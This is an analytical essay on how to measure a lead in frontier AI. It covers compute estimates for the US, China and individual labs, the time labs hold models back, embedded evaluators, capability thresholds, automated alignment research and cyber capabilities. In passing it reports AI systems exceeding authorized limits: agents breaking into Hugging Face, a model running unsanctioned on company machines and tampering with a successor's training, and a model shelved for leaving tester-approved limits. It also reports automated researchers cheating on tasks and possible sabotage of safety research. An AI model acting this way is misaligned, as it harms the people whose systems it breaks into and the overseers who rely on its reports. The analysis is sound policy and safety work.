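| Epoch AI | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | about 7× |
| Astral Codex Ten | Each country's total computing power | 10× |
| Epoch AI | Five American owners against all Chinese companies, end of 2025 | about 13× |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's production against Huawei's, 2026 | about 26× |

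The comparison of manufacturers gives the largest ratio because it leaves out the Nvidia chips that China already has. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Sevenfold is probably the best estimate of the advantage in hardware located in each country, but China could have more hardware than Epoch's data show. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's records of Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because their coverage is limited and China discloses little.

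Epoch AI based its estimates for individual developers on the electric power they said they had available, and filled gaps in these disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The estimates are for December 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
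| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s, but its AI lab used less than a third of that, since Google also rents chips to other companies and uses some for its own products. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used less than half.

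These tables are already a year old. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

### The largest project matters more than the national total

A country can't use all its chips to train one model unless someone pools them. This is the main reason the AI Futures Project gives for expecting China to be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's compute. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10% of the world's compute. American chips remain spread across companies, so the leading American company has 15% to 20%. America's fivefold advantage therefore shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between the two countries' largest projects.

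More recent figures suggest the gap could become even smaller. Epoch's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Two-thirds of that is about 1.3 million, slightly more than Anthropic had and about three-quarters of OpenAI's total. At fivefold annual growth, OpenAI's remaining advantage would amount to about two and a half months.

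America could also concentrate its chips, and it has far more of them than China. The AI Futures Project notes that its own assumptions favour China. But merging American projects would require the government or the companies to act, and either would take time. A leader that planned its pause around the national total would be relying on chips that belong to its competitors.

For the same reason, the national hardware advantage gives an American company no lead over an American rival. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic, which is a little over three months of growth at OpenAI's pace. It had 10% more than Google DeepMind, which is less than a month of growth. The national advantage helps with domestic competition only if the government makes every leading American developer slow down at once. Safety rules like those Alexander discusses come close to this, because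 they apply to all the large American companies.

Access to hardware can also shift quickly between developers in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. If a leader gave up part of its rented capacity during a pause, the cloud company could offer those chips to the leader's closest rival.

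### Efficiency helps the follower during a pause

Hardware also protects old capabilities poorly, because the cost of reaching a given level falls so fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the performance *p* that a developer can get from an investment of *i* dollars as

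p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h turns dollars into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips improve the first and better algorithms the second.

These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, so developers who could already afford the old level can now exceed it. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the medium-sized company and eventually the individual, by which time the large company has reached a better one.

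As a rough illustration, suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to train today's best model in about 19 months. By then, a leader that had continued to develop could get ten times as much effective compute from an unchanged budget.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the developers who invest most in compute to remain ahead as long as performance has no ceiling. Their lead could grow, since they have usually raised their spending faster than everyone else. But this depends on the leader continuing to train better models. A leader that pauses no longer benefits from the performance effect, while the access effect still helps its followers.

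The leading developer's hardware is still useful in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could run more or faster copies of their models to detect attacks by people using weaker ones. This is more promising in cybersecurity than in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped design.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

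Export controls limit what China can buy, but chips have reached it anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as missing or diverted, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000.

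The combined estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Adding it to Chinese companies' holdings lowers the ownership ratio from about 13 to between 8 and 9. At the top of Epoch's range, the five American companies would still own more than five times as much as China.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US issued a rule against such rentals, which the president of the Chinese company Tencent said "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping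 AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The same article describes a study that found patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow China to buy.

Legal sales have been just as changeable. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of its older Hopper chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s, the strongest chips in that family, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so these chips equal almost a third of China's stock at the end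 of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A rival that can't copy this hardware can still buy it if both governments agree.

Chinese-made chips are a smaller threat to the American lead for now. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, it could produce as little as 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's usable supply that year, it would produce about 11% of Nvidia's output.

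The H100 equivalent can still make China look weaker than it is for some purposes. It measures arithmetic, but running a model often depends more on how fast the chip can read from memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. The unit also leaves out software, where Huawei is at a disadvantage. Epoch describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

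### Stolen models

Training a model may take a huge stock of chips, but a thief who steals its weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without needing those chips. Those who rely on a hardware lead reply that the thief still needs chips to use the model widely and to train its successor. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals finished models and algorithmic secrets but never fully catches up. If both countries had the same model and America had seven times as many chips, America could run roughly seven times as many copies.

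This is a good reply for a leader in a long economic or scientific competition. It is weaker for a leader that is using its lead to pause training and work on safety, because extra chips would restore the lead only after training resumed. A few copies of a model could also be enough for a cyber attack.

### Why sevenfold hardware buys only months

A sevenfold advantage in chips translates into a lag of only six or seven months mostly because AI develops so fast. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a sevenfold advantage equals less than nine months of growth, and at 30-fold a year it equals about seven. Doubling the advantage to 14-fold would add only about two and a half to three months.

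Individual developers differ by similar amounts. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced chips when DeepSeek had barely 1%. At 15-fold annual growth, a five- to tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of seven to ten months, so the lag expected from hardware alone is slightly longer than the observed lag. Distillation and rented chips could explain the difference.

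Leading developers also use much of their compute for things other than training their next model. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into training, and it can skip some experiments by copying the methods that worked for the leader.

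## The lead as unreleased internal capability

Some people define the lead as the gap between the best systems each developer has, including those it hasn't released. They do this because chip counts only give an idea of what a developer could build, and release dates only show when it chose to sell what it had built, so both miss a model that a company has finished but uses only in-house.

This definition fits a pause well, because a leader that stops advancing stops at its best internal model, which its safety researchers would examine and use as an assistant. The danger also starts with the internal model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues against relying on tests shortly before release. Such tests suit products like cars, which mainly endanger the customer, but an AI system can do harm before it has any customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators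 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that runs without permission on the company's own computers and a model that tampers with its successor's training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research points out that testing the finished model couldn't have prevented this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

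### Correcting the public lag

Suppose the leader first has some capability on date t_L and releases it after a holding time h_L, while the follower has it on date t_F and releases it after h_F. The public lag is the time between the two releases:

public lag = (t_F + h_F) − (t_L + h_L)

The true lag is t_F − t_L, the time between the dates on which each developer first had the capability. Rearranging gives

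true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

For example, suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and the follower finishes an equally good one on 1 July and releases it on 1 August. The public lag is four months. The leader held its model for three months and the follower for one, so the true lag is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months.

The correction can also shrink a lead. If the leader releases its model the day it is ready and the follower holds its own back for three months, a public lag of four months corresponds to a true lag of one month. If the follower held its model for five months, it had the capability a month before the supposed leader. If both held their models for the same length of time, the public lag equals the true lag.

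A leader knows its own holding time, meaning how long it keeps a capability internal before release, but not the follower's. If the public lag is four months and the leader's holding time is three, the true lag is seven months minus the follower's holding time. If that is anywhere from zero to four months, the true lag is between three and seven months. At the low end, the leader can't finish a four-month repair before the follower catches up, while at the high end it has three months to spare.

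A leader with a six-month true lag can't pause for all six months if it cares about its market, even if the follower needs that long to catch up. If it does, and both developers then finish equally good models on the same day, the follower will start selling its model two months earlier because its holding time is shorter. To stay ahead in released models as well, the leader can pause for only four months, which is the public lag.

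It is also hard to say when a developer "has" a capability. A model fresh from pre-training can't yet do everything it will be able to do after reinforcement learning, so counting from the end of pre-training overstates how long the developer has held a capability. Counting to the release date can understate it, because safeguards may stop the public from using some of what the model can do. For months after the model goes on sale, staff working without those safeguards may have a dangerous cyber capability that the public lacks.

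### How long developers have held models

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card (the safety document published with the model), and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. For recent models, an outsider has to count from the earliest dated sign that the model existed, so most of the holding times below are minimums.

| Model | Known | Inferred | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
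| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 | The August version could already do most of what the released one could | about 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March 2026. Anthropic gave selected organizations access in April and released a model of the same class generally in June | The March version was about as capable as the June model | at least 10 weeks to general release |
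| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI warned about the unreleased model's cyber abilities on 7 August 2026 and began releasing it on 3 September | Staff had been using it before the warning | at least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI announced a result from it in September 2026 and published 722 of its manuscripts on 6 October | It shares a base model with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November | at least 7 weeks, or 9 if the inference is wrong |
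| GPT-6.1 Astra | On 28 September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved its October release | GPT-6.2 Astra can do whatever GPT-6.1 Astra could | at least 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic finished training it in July 2026 and had not released it by early November | It is more capable than Anthropic's released models | at least 3 months |

Even the GPT-4 figure needs a qualification, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given the public access to an early version of the model five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

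OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what testers had authorized it to do. The model may never be released, so its holding time has no known end. For measuring a lead, the useful date is when the public gets an equally capable model, which was probably when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Version numbers don't help much in finding that date, because OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series whose prices IBTimes UK compares with those of its successor.

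The mathematics model is the least certain case. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's important results began after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (lower is better). It is a guess that GPT-6.2 uses the same base model. If it doesn't, OpenAI may still be keeping the mathematics model unreleased in December.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two unreleased Anthropic models besides Model 2, one that finished training in August or September and one in September or October. Anthropic also has an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is at least four years old. An unreleased model isn't necessarily better, since it may be a failed experiment or a step towards something the company did release. But employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model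 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because the staff answered with little thought, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but the polls at least suggest that employees noticed a difference.

The recent holding times in the table are minimums and could easily be too low by several months, so the apparent fall since GPT-4 may not be real.

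Correcting for unreleased models probably lengthens the measured lead over China. If the best American developer holds its models for two to three months before release and the best Chinese developer holds its models for one, a public lag of six to seven months becomes a true lag of seven to nine. The one-month figure is an assumption. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights have reason to release quickly, because doing so wins them users and attention, but they could still keep a better model for themselves.

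Counting unreleased models could change whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. In autumn 2026, their released models were at most a few weeks apart, and both companies had held unreleased models for much longer than that. A difference of one or two months in how long they held models back would be enough to reverse the order, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

### Why developers hold models back

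A release date depends on several things besides the model's capability, and some of them matter more to one developer than to another.

Safety testing is the reason developers give most readily for holding back a model. OpenAI spent much of the time before GPT-4's release on it, and a failed test ended the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparing released models therefore tends to understate a careful developer's lead, especially over a follower that skips the tests.

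A company can afford to let a few thousand employees use a model that it couldn't afford to offer to a billion people, so it may delay release until it has enough chips or a cheaper version. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A developer with a strong but expensive model in September would have had a good commercial reason to wait for savings like these.

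A company whose rival has just taken first place in the rankings may bring a release forward, while one that is comfortably ahead loses few customers by waiting. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses a stronger reason to wait, which is that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, its developer may gain more by using computing power to run it on that research than by selling access to it. The companies with the best models would then have the least reason to show them to outsiders, and public comparisons would leave out the most capable models.

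Regulation has a similar effect when its duties begin at release. A developer that must publish a safety report with each new model can delay the report by keeping the model in-house. It can also release a model in one country before another, so the release date depends on which country is counted.

The last reason to hold a model back is fear of distillation, which is much easier once the model is on sale. In a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorized distillation. Effective protections weaken this reason. Without them, a leader that wants to protect its lead may sell only its second-best model.

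### Withholding as a way to keep a lead

Holding a model back can lengthen a lead as well as hide it. A follower that can't use the leader's new model can't distil it or study its behaviour to work out what its makers did differently.

Anthropic evidently thinks that information about its methods would help its rivals. It invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating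 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also acknowledged that the cuts were made partly for commercial reasons and made METR's work harder to check. A company that cared only about profit would also have an incentive to make these cuts, so they don't prove that safety was the real reason.

Withholding a model protects a lead less well when the developer announces what the model has done. OpenAI did not release its mathematics model but published 722 manuscripts, which showed rivals that such results were possible. Rivals can benefit from knowing this even without access to the model, because they no longer have to wonder whether a line of research is worth the money. The manuscripts are presumably too few to be much use for distillation.

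Withholding a model can also reduce safety. If a leader keeps a model with strong cyber abilities to itself, the people who defend hospitals and power grids can't use it to find weaknesses in those systems. Restricted access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is a compromise that lets chosen defenders use the model while giving would-be distillers far fewer chances to collect its outputs. Secrecy also means a rival government can't see how large the lead is, so it may assume the worst and race harder, which would use up the months that secrecy was supposed to save.

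### What outsiders can see

When Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025, there were hardly any rules for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a system available only within its own organization. California and the European Union have since introduced some.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must publish a report on a particular model only when they release it, so the law leaves the public unaware of how long they hold it internally before then.

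Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report by the time the model goes on the European market. The AI Act, the law behind the code, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or after they know it will. The Commission can therefore learn that a large model exists before the public does, but the notice needn't reveal how capable the model is. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

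Both sets of rules are about risk, and neither requires a developer to reveal how far ahead it is. A quarterly summary would also be a slow way to track a lead. If a developer is six months ahead, an official who gets updates every three months could be relying on information that is three months old, half the length of the lead.

Developers sometimes reveal more than they have to, as OpenAI did when it published its perplexity figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. This gap is good evidence that OpenAI has a better model internally than any it sells.

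But nobody can convert that gap into a lead over Anthropic, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't improve steadily as models become more capable. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is far more capable. A rival that judged OpenAI by perplexity in 2025 would therefore have seen almost no progress.

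OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" hints that an earlier model had met the threshold in-house, since it would otherwise be unnecessary, but it may just be careful drafting. Outsiders who have to rely on such wording to estimate a company's lead are not well informed.

### Embedded evaluators

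The most direct way to find out what unreleased capabilities a company has is to have independent evaluators examine them from inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and giving them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has so far gone further. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations. The company says it can't publish some relevant facts, such as details of its compute and training, so it wants evaluators to see them and report what they conclude.

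METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began before this programme and is separate from it, but it shows how useful inside data can be. Anthropic had earlier estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included newer unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) argues that the released models alone could have suggested a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule out that reading. METR saw a lot, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

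The information also reached the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the July date, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

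OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organizations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will have access to selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It also intends to carry out a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
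- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics replied that this is less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that METR's assignment is narrower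 than the one METR proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms the point about METR. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

These restrictions matter for measuring a lead because an evaluator who works on one training run, or on the quality of one set of tests, might never learn that a stronger model is running elsewhere in the company. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's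 promise, and the published terms support that conclusion.

Even full access would leave some questions unanswered. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, whose Plan C relies on a company's lead, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident.

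Most of these evaluators see one company at a time, but measuring a lead requires comparing two. METR has come closest to being able to do this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within the same four weeks. It used that access to study whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, not to rank the companies. But an organization with the same access could run identical tests on each company's best internal model and tell a government how far apart the top two were, without publishing anything about how either company had built its model. All the companies would have to agree, including the one that expected to come last. No Chinese developer took part in METR's study, so a comparison limited to the same companies couldn't measure the American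 lead over China.

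## Which capabilities make a lead matter for safety

A developer can lead overall and still trail in one ability, as OpenAI did in software engineering in September 2026. So even if evaluators could run identical tests on every company's best internal model, someone would still have to decide which results matter.

When a leader pauses, AI systems that can do safety research let it get more done before it has to resume. Other capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, make it more dangerous for a rival to catch up. A leader could be a year ahead in all three of these and still have systems that are no help with safety. It could pause for a long time, but its human researchers would have to do all the safety research, which Kokotajlo expects to take more than a decade. Greenblatt's Plan C takes only months because it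 ends with the leader handing the remaining work to AI systems.

### Automating AI research

A developer that automates AI research can use that automation to improve its systems at almost everything else. Anthropic says it watches AI research especially closely partly because fast progress there could make every other threat in its scaling policy "develop very quickly". A lead in this capability gives a developer time to prepare before a rival can speed up in the same way. The capability is hard to measure with a single test. Time horizons and OpenAI's completion rates for research tasks each cover part of a researcher's job, and the results of speed-up studies depend on which tasks the experimenters choose.

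Anthropic's promise to delay development while it has a significant lead applies only to what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Models that did the same work for four times what the staff cost would count, but models that did it for 50 times as much wouldn't.
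- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the normal rate. The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or chips, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

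Anthropic has had trouble defining the second case. In February 2026, the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities. The two can differ a lot, since researchers who work twice as fast may still be limited by the same number of chips.

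The July version of the policy addresses a harder case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress but progress is no faster than before. Suppose that easy discoveries run out, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI systems restore it to that pace. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend could continue without speeding up. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

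This is difficult partly because nobody can observe how fast AI would be progressing without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which is very close to a doubling. But Anthropic would still have to judge how much of the increase came from automation, and whether that earlier period is the right baseline. An earlier, lower threshold, called AI R&D-4, was also hard to apply. Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

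The definition of "highly capable" also excludes models that could break into almost any network or help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic's promise about its lead wouldn't apply to these models, though the company would still be free to pause and has other safeguards for them.

If AI systems meet the threshold by replacing the research staff, a pause would probably be useful to Anthropic, because some of those staff work on safety and the systems would have to be able to do their jobs too. A pause might not be useful if the systems meet the threshold by doubling the rate of progress, since they could do that by writing better training code and still be poor at finding out whether a model is deceiving its makers.

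### Doing alignment research

The best evidence that AI systems can do some of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the task of reducing ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

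For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip once a monitoring system had approved the code. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used a forum to share what they had learned. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

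Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the fraction of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of its gap to 100%. The score for each fault was the geometric mean of these fractions across its three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero for that fault.

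Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The humans covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20%. That comparison favors the agents because it uses their best attempt but the average human one. Anthropic reports a 20% advantage over the best human proposal. The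 agents also had about 150 tries, while the humans had one and never saw their results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

A second experiment is more relevant to a leader short of time. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full process. If all safety work went like this, a lead of a few months would be more than enough.

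But much of it probably won't. All ten faults already had good tests, and without a test an agent has no score to improve. The agents were mostly refining known techniques. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. Many of the repairs on Soares's list, such as learning to tell a system's thoughts apart, have no agreed test and no standard technique to refine. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, though never in a method they reported.

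The agents could try so many ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some faults may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise a more serious objection. Setting aside the possibilities that the AI systems doing the research sabotage it or that nobody finds a solution, they argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks that people can't check reliably. The results could therefore look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. A leader that trusted a persuasive but mistaken safety case would end its pause early and train the next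 model, when it could have kept working or asked for help had it known it had failed. Extra months would help only if the leader used them to check the results.

I think this is a strong reason not to rely on AI for all the work in a pause, but only a weak reason not to use it for the measurable part. If agents could handle sycophancy and hidden instructions in a week, human researchers would have more time for the problems that only they can judge, though perhaps still not enough.

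Safety research is also the one capability in which a leader should want its rivals to catch up. Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers. This does little harm to safety, because a rival that uses the code to make its own models more honest is less dangerous when those models become as capable as Anthropic's.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

When AI systems are good at finding software flaws, a rival that catches up can use its systems to exploit them. A leader that pauses can use its own systems to find and fix flaws first, but this works only if the owners of vulnerable machines install the fixes in time.

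The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. The gap matters particularly for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded one, its developer can't monitor them, withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the preparation time at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

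AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years' experience in security. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best at cyber tasks even when new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was more than seven months. That is outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but these tests are closer to what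 a real attacker would do.

Both Chinese models were compared with American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short; Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks in the same month as Mythos Preview.

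Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, had not caught up with the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The American models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 did this with none. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28 or 29.

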